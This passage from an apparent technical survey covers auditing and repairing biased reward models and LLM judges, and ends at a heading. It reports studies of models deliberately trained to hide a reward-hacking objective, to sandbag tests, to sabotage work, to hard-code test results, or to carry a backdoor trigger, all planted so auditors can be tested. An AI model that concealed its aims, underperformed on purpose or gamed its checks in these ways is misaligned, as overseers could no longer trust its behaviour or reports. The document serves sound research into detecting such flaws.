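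A simpler precaution is to shift the activations only as far as the real cue does. The auditor measures how far the cue moves them along the direction, steers by that distance, and checks whether the score changes about as much as it does with the cue. One result from Xu and colleagues comes close to this. Steering with a direction from the middle of the network at a strength of 5.7 moved the scores by 1.74 points, compared with 1.66 for the written note about reviewers. That is more persuasive than the headline figure of 3.43, which needed a strength of 75.75 near the last layer. The match could still be a coincidence, because the researchers didn't choose the strength to equal the shift the note produces.

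If the activations for a property lie along a curve, even a short push in a straight line can move them outside their natural range, because the line leaves the curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that follows the curve instead. The method needs enough examples to map the curve, which an auditor may have for a graded cue such as length but not for a note about an extremist.

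None of this shows that the judge's output depends on the direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) distinguishes steering, which tests whether a direction can change the output, from erasure, which tests whether the output depends on it. To test a bias by erasure, the auditor leaves the cue in the text, removes the direction from the activations, and checks whether the bias disappears. Most of the length bias disappeared when Mukherjee and Sitaram removed a length direction. Xu and colleagues did something close to this when they subtracted their directions from answers with cues. But subtracting a fixed amount may raise the score of any answer, so the auditor should also do it to clean answers. If their scores rise just as much, the subtraction raises scores in general, and the smaller gap is not evidence that the judge relied on the cue.

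## Testing the audit on models with a known flaw

An audit that uses all of these methods and finds nothing wrong with a judge is reassuring only if the audit would have found a flaw that was there. To test this, researchers plant a flaw in a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. The share of planted flaws that the auditors find is the audit's detection rate. If the researchers also include models without a planted flaw, the share of these that the auditors wrongly report as flawed is the false-alarm rate.

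### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 20 of every 100 reward models have a serious bias, and that an audit wrongly flags 10% of the 80 sound ones. It therefore clears 72 sound models. The number of flawed models it also clears depends on its detection rate:

| Detection rate | Flawed models cleared | Sound models cleared | Chance that a cleared model is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 72 | 5% |
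| 30% | 14 | 72 | 16% |
| 10% | 18 | 72 | 20% |

If p is the share of models with a flaw before the audit, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance in the right-hand column is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In this example, an audit that flags 10% of flawed models also flags 10% of sound ones, so a clean result leaves the chance of a flaw unchanged at 20%.

A few planted flaws aren't enough to measure an audit's detection rate precisely. An audit that finds only 55% of flaws would still find five out of five about one time in 20.

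Repeating an audit finds more flaws but also raises more false alarms. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes open-ended audits of models with a planted preference for either owls or Fanta. In roughly 25% of sessions, the automated auditor reported a bias towards nuclear energy that nobody had planted. If the sessions were independent and one such report were enough to fail a model, 94% of models would fail within ten sessions for this reason alone. The researchers therefore count how many sessions end with the auditor reporting the same preference.

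Human auditors raise false alarms too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team audited five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. In the first phase, the team missed one of those two and wrongly flagged all three of the others, partly because the researchers had given some models harmless quirks such as double negatives.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a better result on an easier problem. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores revealed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but left this evidence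 out when it summarised thousands of transcripts. An auditor who reports only a judge's average bias could lose evidence in the same way.

### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

In the best-known test of this kind, Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to behave in ways it had learned reward models favour, and to hide that it was doing so. The reward-model biases it exploited were invented, and the audited model was a chatbot that writes answers rather than a judge that scores them.

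Training had two stages. In the first, the model read made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. In the second, example answers and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

The other five biases were used to check whether the intended flaw had been planted. A model pursuing high reward scores would have a reason to show them, whereas a model that had only learned 47 separate habits would not. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B, using a simpler second stage, and their model acted on the held-out biases. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well, so researchers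 can't assume they have planted the flaw they intended.

The researchers also tested how well the model concealed its flaw. Before the final round of training, an automated interrogator could get the model to explain that it was exploiting reward-model biases. After that round, the interrogator almost never could, even when it knew what the model was hiding.

Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated Anthropic's original model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams found the objective using the model's weights and samples of its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and failed despite extensive efforts. Since the successful teams had both weights and data, their results don't show which of the two they needed.

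Later work suggests that success depends mainly on access to the training data. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an automated auditor play the same game. It won 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. They had also used this game to develop the auditor, so it may win less often on other models. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to its wins.

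### What the SAEs contributed

In the original game, researchers used SAEs to find features that activated in connection with the hidden objective, even on harmless requests. Supporters of SAEs cite this exercise. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that in the automated version, the auditor could win with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model, but not with one trained on text that left out the invented study. The SAE may therefore have been mostly an elaborate way to search for the incriminating documents.

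The replication's results are slightly more favorable to SAEs. In a published SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents, one feature was active when the model exploited several biases, such as recommending films or adding needless decimal places. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry. An auditor who didn't know the answer might have overlooked the feature, and the researchers say they don't know whether it would have helped.

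Anthropic also compared eight techniques after the game, when the answer was known. Some needed no access to the model's internals. Training had taught the model not to reveal its objective when it wrote as the assistant, so researchers had it write the user's next message instead. This revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, compared with 11.4% when the model continued a text that described the assistant in the third person. Low rates can be enough when samples are easy to generate, but in the replication both methods almost always failed once the model had learned to conceal its objective.

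Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a newer tool for examining a model's internals, the natural language autoencoder. One language model describes an activation vector in words, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. With this tool, automated auditors could identify the hidden objective without access to training data, while SAEs trained on the same generic text didn't reliably help.

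The results call for caution because the describing model began as a copy of the audited model and may have inherited knowledge of the invented study. The descriptions also sometimes contain false details, and a tool trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from internals, which they thought earlier rules had undervalued.

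### What carries over to judges

The blind design and the check on held-out behaviour also apply to judges. Training data is probably useful for auditing judges too, since a simple count of phrases in the preference data exposed the imbalance that led one reward model to give lower scores to responses containing web addresses.

The methods that succeeded transfer less well to reward models. A standard reward model outputs only a number, so an auditor can't ask it to write as the user. It also hasn't been trained to hide its flaws, and an auditor can change an answer and measure how the score changes. The failure of the team without internal access is therefore weak evidence that outside tests of judges would fail.

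The game also had a different goal, which was to find the common cause of many odd behaviours. An auditor of a judge mostly needs a list of the cues that affect its verdicts, and natural language autoencoders did not significantly increase the number of behaviours that auditors found.

### Fifty-six chatbots with hidden behaviours

One model is too few to compare auditing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour (example conversations or documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to confess produced 56 models. An automated auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

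The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools did not use the audited model's internals. With each, a second language model wrote many varied prompts, and the auditor read the results. The auditor succeeded 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which had the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format.

Internal tools helped only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned it from conversations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Overall, steering models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't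 have.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the auditor. In one set of models, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong clue, because the models cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The auditor still asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Auditors also neglected useful tools. They never tried simple text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

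SAEs did help on one model, which had a hidden scepticism towards AI regulation. They increased the auditor's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16, but two of the outside tools reached 15 out of 16 on the same model.

These figures aren't quite detection rates as in the earlier example, because every model had a planted behaviour and the auditor always had to make ten guesses. It could never clear a model, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. If an audit of reward models found only 22% of flaws, a clean result in the earlier example would lower the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 18%.

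### Planted rules for yes-or-no decisions

*Pando*, another 2026 benchmark, is closer to the problem of a judge that relies on a spurious cue. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model to make decisions such as whether to buy a car. Each input lists ten facts, and a planted rule uses one to four of them. For example, a model might answer yes for any car with high horsepower, whatever its colour.

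An LLM auditor saw ten random inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote down the rule it thought the model followed. Another LLM used this rule to predict the model's decisions on other inputs. The researchers also controlled what the models revealed about themselves. Some had learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some had no training in explaining. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

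| Extra information for the auditor | No explanation training | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When a model could explain itself truthfully, asking it worked better than any internal tool. Otherwise, only the gradient-based methods helped. They measure how sensitive the gap between "yes" and "no" is to each part of the input. Relevance patching, a refinement of these methods, estimates the effect of patching.

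Zhong and colleagues also used the car decisions to examine what the tools' scores depended on. For relevance patching, whether a fact was part of the planted rule explained about 56% of the variation in scores, beyond what the fact's identity and value explained. For the logit lens, it explained only 2%, while the fact's identity explained 47%. The logit lens mostly showed that the model was reading about colour, for example, whether or not colour affected the decision. Because the rule was known, the test could distinguish information that was decodable from information that causally influenced the decision.

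The benchmark probably understates what outside tests can do, because the auditor couldn't choose the ten inputs. With a real judge, counterfactual pairs would often identify the relevant facts directly. Relevance patching had its largest advantage, about 10 percentage points, when the auditor had the fewest examples (three).

### Biases in medical decisions

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases in models that answer multiple-choice medical questions. A "model organism" is a model with a planted flaw, named by analogy with laboratory animals. One bias favoured diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, another aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third low doses for Asian patients. The researchers tested each bias on paired questions with and without the relevant patient detail, so that a model couldn't pass the check by always choosing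 the same kind of answer.

They then gave an automated auditor 163 of these models, along with ten examples of biased answers from each. SAE features, honesty steering and a refined version of the logit lens all helped it identify the racial bias. Steering made its reports on the age bias worse by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. When the auditor had no internal tools, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Many LLM judges also write an explanation before their verdict, so reading these explanations is an obvious baseline for any internal audit.

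### Are planted flaws easier to find?

Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model on a small dataset focused on that flaw. A natural bias in a reward model more often comes from slight imbalances spread across a large preference dataset. Planting a flaw in the usual way may leave unusually clear traces, in which case audits would do better on planted flaws than on natural ones.

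In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant each of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that all versions showed the quirk about equally often. In the most realistic method, they altered or added examples in the preference data from the model's original training. They then looked for the quirk using activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

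The oracles' average accuracy was 41.1% across all the trained models, but only 10.8% for those trained with the realistic method. It was 16.3% for another set of models that learned the quirk by imitating answers from a model that already had it. All these models were small, at about a billion parameters, and the ranking of the other methods changed between quirks. Even so, the result suggests that detection rates for ordinary planted flaws probably overstate how well audits would detect the natural biases of reward models. Szablewski and colleagues also found that the best results generally required comparing a model with its predecessor. An auditor may be able to compare a reward model with the language model it was built from, although the comparison would also show everything legitimate that reward training added.

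Planting can also make a flaw harder to find by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace showed that *Pando*'s models had become worse at ordinary conversation, and that their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more useful the logit lens became for working out its rule. Some of the logit lens's poor performance in *Pando* may therefore be a side effect of the planting. Wang, Bau and Wallace note that this evidence is only correlational. The pattern also didn't hold for models with the medical gender bias, where those that kept more of their conversational ability revealed less about the bias.

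The models in *AuditBench* are trained to hide their flaws, which is another reason planted flaws can be harder to find. This makes it a reasonable test for chatbots that might hide their aims, but a pessimistic one for ordinary judges, whose developers haven't trained them to deny a preference for long answers.

### Planting a bias in a judge

The nearest equivalents for judges put the bias outside the judge's network. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers added a bonus to an LLM judge's score whenever another judge detected a chosen feature:

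biased score = original score + α × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α sets the strength of the bias. They added four kinds of bias this way to study how models trained on the score learn to exploit them. The planted biases in the evolutionary search for reward-model biases worked in a similar way. Such tests can measure how well outside methods detect a bias of known strength, but they can't test internal tools, because nothing in the judge's activations produces the bonus.

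The film-review classifier had a planted bias in its weights that made it rely on actors' names, and the researchers found the attention heads responsible by patching. But they knew which names to look for, so the experiment didn't measure whether an auditor would have discovered the bias.

A full test for reward models would combine the two approaches. Researchers could add a cue to slightly more of the preferred answers than the rejected ones throughout a normal preference dataset, and train several reward models with different cues and strengths. They would mix these with reward models trained on the unaltered data, which may have natural biases but not the planted ones. Two groups of blind auditors would work with the same budget, one using only outside tests and the other also able to use internal tools. Comparing the groups' misses and false alarms would show whether access to internals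 helped and how strong a bias must be for either group to find it.

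## Repairing a judge once a bias is found

Once an audit finds a bias, the developer can adjust the judge's verdicts, alter its activations as it runs, edit the weight it gives a feature, retrain it on new examples, or make it discard information before scoring. This list runs roughly from the smallest change to the largest.

Any of these repairs can also make correct verdicts wrong. A judge that favours long answers will often be correct, because the long answer is often better. The developer should therefore test a repair separately on comparisons where a cue such as length points to the worse answer and on those where it points to the better one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) splits its test set this way. Two existing corrections for length often raised accuracy where length was misleading but lowered it where length was helpful. The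 paper's own method, which intervenes on individual neurons, raised accuracy on the misleading comparisons for length, word overlap and exclamation marks without reducing overall accuracy. For a cue based on paragraphs, it lowered accuracy on the misleading comparisons.

### Correcting the score or the instructions

The simplest repair for a reward model leaves the model alone and subtracts the cue's estimated effect from the score:

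corrected score = r(x, y) − g(length of y)

Here the curve g describes how the reward tends to change with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* uses a small model to learn g, because the effect may not follow a straight line.

Before using this repair, the auditor must measure the effect among answers to the same prompt. A reward model may give high scores to answers about programming, which also tend to be long. Correcting scores with a curve fitted to all prompts together would then penalise long answers, even if the model didn't score longer answers higher within any one prompt.

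Lamparth and colleagues found this in practice when they applied a published calibration method to five reward models and had each model pick the best of many answers. Across a pooled set of general prompts, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, the four newer models ended up favouring shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before calibration. On school mathematics, all five ended up favouring longer answers, and one model's accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points.

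A developer can easily change an LLM judge's instructions to tell it to ignore a cue. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied cues such as citation formatting and source labels in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, and found that such instructions can also make the judge worse at detecting real differences in quality. They recommend reporting any increase in ties alongside the reduction in bias, because a judge that calls every pair a tie has no bias but is useless.

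*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests a more elaborate instruction, in which the judge gives a verdict, criticises it for a named bias and then decides again. For most combinations of judge and bias, this gave higher accuracy than naming the bias in the original prompt or getting the criticism from a separate model trained to detect bias. It also rarely did worse than the ordinary prompt, but the auditor still has to know which bias to name.

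### Removing a direction as the judge runs

Fein and colleagues repair reward models by removing a direction from the final activation vector. The direction p is again a difference of averages, for example between padded and concise correct answers, rescaled to length 1. The edit is the same as in ablation, but with an adjustable strength α:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Because the score is a weighted sum of the final activations, with weights w, the edit changes it by −α(p · h)(w · p). If an answer's activations lie 3 units along the length direction (p · h = 3) and w · p = 0.2, removing that direction fully (α = 1) lowers the score by 0.6. The repair is therefore another correction to the output, but it measures the cue from the model's own activations, so nobody has to specify a curve.

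This worked fairly well for length. Fein and colleagues estimated a direction from 293 prompts and had each of five reward models choose among 64 answers to each of 512 other prompts. The average within-prompt correlation between reward and length, again ignoring sign, fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The chosen answers improved for four of the five models on a measure that controls for length. The repair beat the calibration method on both measures. Accuracy on school mathematics rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

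They also checked for general damage. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together lowered it to the same figure. They had decided to accept a loss of up to five points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The loss was small, but a developer should set a stricter limit.

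The right removal strength varies between models. Fein and colleagues removed directions for stated confidence and measured how well the reward models' preferred confidence level matched correctness. For one model, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, although half-strength removal did no harm. The second model's preference for confident answers had apparently contained useful information.

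The method did not fix sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models sided with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. An auditor should therefore test whether a direction separates the bias from similar but legitimate behavior before anyone uses it for a repair.

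### Separating justified from unjustified self-preference

An LLM judge that prefers its own writing may be biased, or its writing may be better. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to correct only the biased verdicts. They had Llama-3.1-8B compare its own summaries of 1,000 articles with summaries by GPT-3.5. Three other LLMs voted on which summary was better, and the researchers checked 283 of these decisions by hand. They discarded comparisons in which a verdict changed with the order of the summaries.

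Llama's choice of its own summary counted as unjustified self-preference if the majority preferred GPT-3.5's summary, and as justified if the majority also chose Llama's. In the remaining group, Llama and the majority both chose GPT-3.5's summary.

The researchers built steering vectors in two ways. Contrastive activation addition is the usual difference of averages, here between runs with unbiased and biased verdicts. In the other method, they used gradient descent to find a vector that minimises

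−log P(Y₊) − log(1 − P(Y₋))

where Y₊ is a verdict for GPT-3.5's summary, Y₋ is the original biased verdict, and P is the judge's probability of giving each verdict with the vector added. This method needed far fewer examples. They built each kind of vector both with prompts that told Llama which summary it had written and with prompts that didn't.

They compared steering with a reminder about self-preference in the prompt and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which retrains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. These are the percentages of verdicts that changed:

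| Repair | Unjustified self-preference (should change) | Both chose GPT-3.5 (should stay) | Justified self-preference (should stay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder in the prompt | 0 | 88 | 100 |
| DPO | 49 | 8 | 11 |
| Contrastive vector, authorship shown | 97 | 20 | 93 |
| Contrastive vector, authorship hidden | 97 | 23 | 87 |
| Optimised vector, authorship shown | 23 | 83 | 78 |
| Optimised vector, authorship hidden | 97 | 50 | 47 |

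Three of the four vectors corrected 97% of the biased verdicts, but all four also overturned many sound ones. If each group contained 100 verdicts, the contrastive vector with authorship hidden would correct 97 and spoil 110. The optimised vector with authorship hidden would correct 97 and spoil 97. DPO would correct only 49, but it would spoil just 19. (Its advantage may be exaggerated, because the researchers trained it on examples from all three groups.)

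Always choosing GPT-3.5's summary would produce changes of 100%, 0% and 100%, and the contrastive vectors come close to that pattern. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference involves several directions or isn't linear. A simpler explanation is that the vectors encode which summary to choose, because the optimisation rewarded verdicts for GPT-3.5 and the biased verdicts were all for Llama. Adding examples of justified self-preference, as verdicts to preserve, might help separate the bias from the choice of summary.

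The figures for the reminder are puzzling because they suggest it reversed every justified verdict for Llama's summary and no unjustified one. That row may report the share of verdicts preserved rather than reversed, since a reminder that did almost nothing would leave about 88% and 100% of the sound verdicts in place.

### Suppressing features or learning a correction

A fixed edit may fail because different answers need different adjustments. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) compares a fixed edit with a learned one. The researchers altered pairs of answers until a reward model reversed a correct preference, for example by adding a warning to the better answer and "This response is helpful and safe" to the worse one. The fixed edit suppresses the SAE features that these alterations activated most, and does so in every answer. The learned edit adds a weighted sum of all the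 SAE features to the score without changing the activations. The weights are trained so that this sum restores the correct preference in altered pairs and stays near zero on ordinary ones.

On safety questions, suppressing the features restored 25% of the preferences that the added phrases had reversed in a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model. Suppression also reversed 16% of the model's correct preferences on ordinary pairs and lowered its RewardBench 2 score from 87.0 to 81.3. The learned correction restored 81% of the reversed preferences, reversed 4% of the correct ones, and left the benchmark score at 86.4. In a smaller model, suppression lowered the benchmark score from 83.0 to 57.9.

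Suppression did much better against a planted backdoor, a trigger word that made a poisoned reward model reverse its preferences. It restored 95% of the preferences on the safety questions, while the learned correction restored 21%. The researchers think the trigger activates a few features, whereas paraphrasing has more diffuse effects. Suppression therefore makes most sense when the audit has shown that a few features produce nearly all of a cue's effect.

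In the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built around a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a developer can make the edit permanent by changing a feature's weight. Before that, the audit must test the feature's label on new texts and look for other features that respond to the same cue.

### Retraining on pairs that isolate quality

Retraining can correct biases that don't lie along one direction, but the developer needs examples that show what should matter. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this called CROME (Causally Robust Reward Modeling) in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. For each prompt, an LLM names the qualities that should count, such as accuracy or completeness, so the developer doesn't need a list of spurious cues. The LLM then rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse in one quality at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer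 the better version.

CROME also teaches the model when to be indifferent. It takes two answers to one question, such as the themes of a seventeenth-century comedy, and pairs them with an unrelated question about computer cables. Neither answer is any use, so the model should score them equally. If Δ is the difference between their scores and σ is the logistic function, the loss for such a pair is

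−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the two answers' scores are equal. A difference of 2 raises it to about 1.13. Any preference between the answers must come from something other than their usefulness, so training discourages that preference without anyone having to specify the cue behind it.

In tests by Srivastava and colleagues on pairwise preference models built from Gemma 2 9B, CROME raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%, with most of the gain in safety and reasoning. RRM, a competing method that mixes in answers to other questions, reached 82.5%. On reWordBench, which alters the text in ways that should preserve the ranking, CROME raised accuracy from 60.0% to 73.1%. It improved results for 21 of 23 kinds of alteration but did 31 points worse on answers with extra code at the end.

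The average also hid losses on RewardBench 2, where overall accuracy rose from 58.0% to 63.6% but accuracy fell from 33.8% to 31.9% on precise instructions and from 63.9% to 61.8% on mathematics. To check for length bias, the researchers used 1,105 comparisons in which the correct answer was shorter by at least 20 tokens. Accuracy on these rose from 65.3% to 83.1%. However, a model that had started to penalise length would also do well on this test, so the test needs a matching set in which the correct answer is longer.

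### Separating length from content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used retraining to correct only length bias. They took 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was longer. GPT-4o-mini then wrote some versions with the same content but a different length, and others with the same length but different content. A classifier removed versions whose content had changed when it should have stayed the same, or stayed the same when it should have changed.

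To diagnose length bias, the researchers had a reference model score the original pairs and versions with altered lengths. They counted a pair as biased if more than half of the length changes reversed the model's preference, and 47% of the pairs met this criterion. They then added corrected pairs to the training data. For example, if the model preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, but preferred B once A had been cut to the same length, they added the shortened A and B with B as the winner. They also added pairs in which A beat a less informative answer of equal length. This produced about 412,000 training pairs. The corrected labels came from the reference model's own verdicts, so any other bias in those verdicts could have entered the new data.

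These are the accuracies of one reward model before and after full retraining, on RewardBench and on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred a clearly shorter answer:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| Difficult chat | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |
| Arena pairs with a shorter winner | 24.9% | 49.3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the repair reduced length bias without reducing general performance. The model's average RewardBench score rose slightly, from 48.6% to 50.6%. But guessing would score 50% on every row of the table, and the retrained model is close to that on all of them. It may have stopped favouring length without learning to recognise quality. It also became less accurate on ordinary chat judgments, which it had been getting right.

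A further experiment suggests that the repaired reward model retained something useful. The researchers trained a language model against each version of the reward model and compared the answers with those of Llama 2 7B. Using the repaired version raised the length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 37.2% and the uncontrolled win rate from 28.5% to 32.6%, with answers little more than half as long. Random scoring would be unlikely to produce these gains, although a simple preference for concise answers might explain part of them.

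### Compressing what the judge can use

The most drastic repair limits the information that reaches the score. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, introduced a reward model with an information bottleneck, a layer that compresses the text's representation. In the general form of the idea, training maximises

(information about the preference) − β × (information about the text)

A larger β forces the model to discard more information. Ideally, it keeps what predicts people's preferences and drops the rest. But a spurious cue such as length also predicts preferences in the training data, so compression alone does not target it.

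In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla (2026) examined what such models discard. They trained SAEs on the representations just before and just after the bottleneck in safety reward models, and tracked which features survived at different values of β. The features they classed as spurious disappeared completely, but features relevant to safety also became weaker. On RewardBench, an ordinary reward model had a higher average score than the best compressed one. They conclude that the bottleneck produces a specialised safety judge at the expense of general ability.

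The disappearance of the spurious features is weaker evidence than the 100% figure makes it seem, because the two SAEs have different dictionaries, and a cue can survive in features with other labels or in the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. Testing the compressed model on counterfactual pairs would show whether its scores still respond to the cue. The benchmark alone showed that the model had lost ability, but the SAEs provided some evidence of what it had lost.

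Other methods apply the constraint to particular cues. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) penalises a reward model during training for depending on a chosen factor, and reports better results on length than with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* extends the approach to several biases at once, including those not linearly related to the score. Both methods require the auditor to identify the cues first.

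### When the bias moves to another cue

A judge's accuracy can stay almost the same while many of its verdicts change. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that adding biasing cues to 3,004 comparisons led one reward model to get 288 wrong that it had previously got right, and 243 right that it had previously got wrong. Its accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, although 18% of its verdicts switched between right and wrong. Similarly, a repair by Mukherjee and Sitaram removed most of a judge's length bias without changing its agreement with people.

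A bias that seems to be gone may also have moved to a correlated cue, as it did when Lamparth and colleagues trained a model with a length penalty. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the repair worked. Hedges add length, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower, so a length penalty further rewards leaving hedges out.

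Length is also linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Disagreeing politely takes more words, so a judge that penalizes length might reward sycophancy. But sycophancy didn't change significantly in Lamparth and colleagues' own training runs.

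A repeat audit that could detect such a shift would have these steps:

1. Repeat the original test, and add comparisons where the cue points to the better answer, to check for overcorrection.
2. Count the verdicts that changed in each direction as well as the overall accuracy.
3. Have the old and repaired judges each pick the best of many new answers, or train a language model briefly against each of them. Do this with at least two starting models from different families.
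4. Compare the resulting answers for correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, and for any other cue on the audit's list.
5. Compare the spread of the scores before and after the repair.

The last step matters because a repair can shrink all the scores. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the ideal trained model gives an answer a probability proportional to

(its original probability) × e^(r/β)

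where r is the reward and β is now the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The trained model then changes less, and a bias may seem to have gone only because training had less effect. The developer should adjust β to compensate before comparing the two judges.

Lamparth and colleagues chose length, confidence and sycophancy as the minimum set of cues to audit because earlier work had linked them. Even this audit could miss a bias that the repair had shifted to a cue it doesn't measure, such as triple spaces, so it makes sense to run an open-ended search again on the repaired judge.

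### Whether internal findings led to better repairs

Removing a direction has the best evidence among the internal repairs, because Fein and colleagues compared it directly with an outside correction on the same reward models. Removing the direction worked better, and it took a few hundred prompts, whereas Kim and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of rewritten pairs. For self-preference, retraining preserved far more sound verdicts than steering did. Neither result shows that internal access is better in general.

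The internal repairs also depended little on discoveries made by examining the models' internals. Fein and colleagues started from known biases and used pairs of texts to find the corresponding directions. The SAE repairs for unstable preferences began with alterations that the researchers had designed. Shi and colleagues did use SAE features to choose which training examples to remove, but they were looking for a known subject, safety. In all of these cases, people already knew what they wanted to change and used the activations as another way to change it.

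Of the methods that don't use internal access, CROME needed the least prior knowledge of the bias, since it required neither a diagnosis nor a list of cues. But it relies on an LLM to decide which qualities matter, and that LLM may be biased too. If the LLM treats a confident tone as making an answer more accurate, the new training pairs will teach the reward model to do the same. The retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this problem by naming the cues, but it clearly helped with only two of the five.

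For now, a developer who finds a simple bias in a reward model, such as a preference for length, could reasonably try removing a direction first, because this takes little compute and is easy to undo. If a repeat audit shows that sound verdicts have changed too, as with sycophancy, retraining is more promising. No study has yet applied both repairs to the same reward model and then trained new models against each version, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

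## Deciding whether an audited judge can oversee stronger models

Most tests of a judge depend on someone knowing the right verdict. Fein and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers, so they could show that padding misled reward models, and Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people vote on every pair. In scalable oversight, the judge grades work that people can't fully check, so the auditor loses much of this evidence. Developers may also have trained the stronger model against the same judge. If so, its answers will differ from those in the audit.

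### Testing a judge without correct answers

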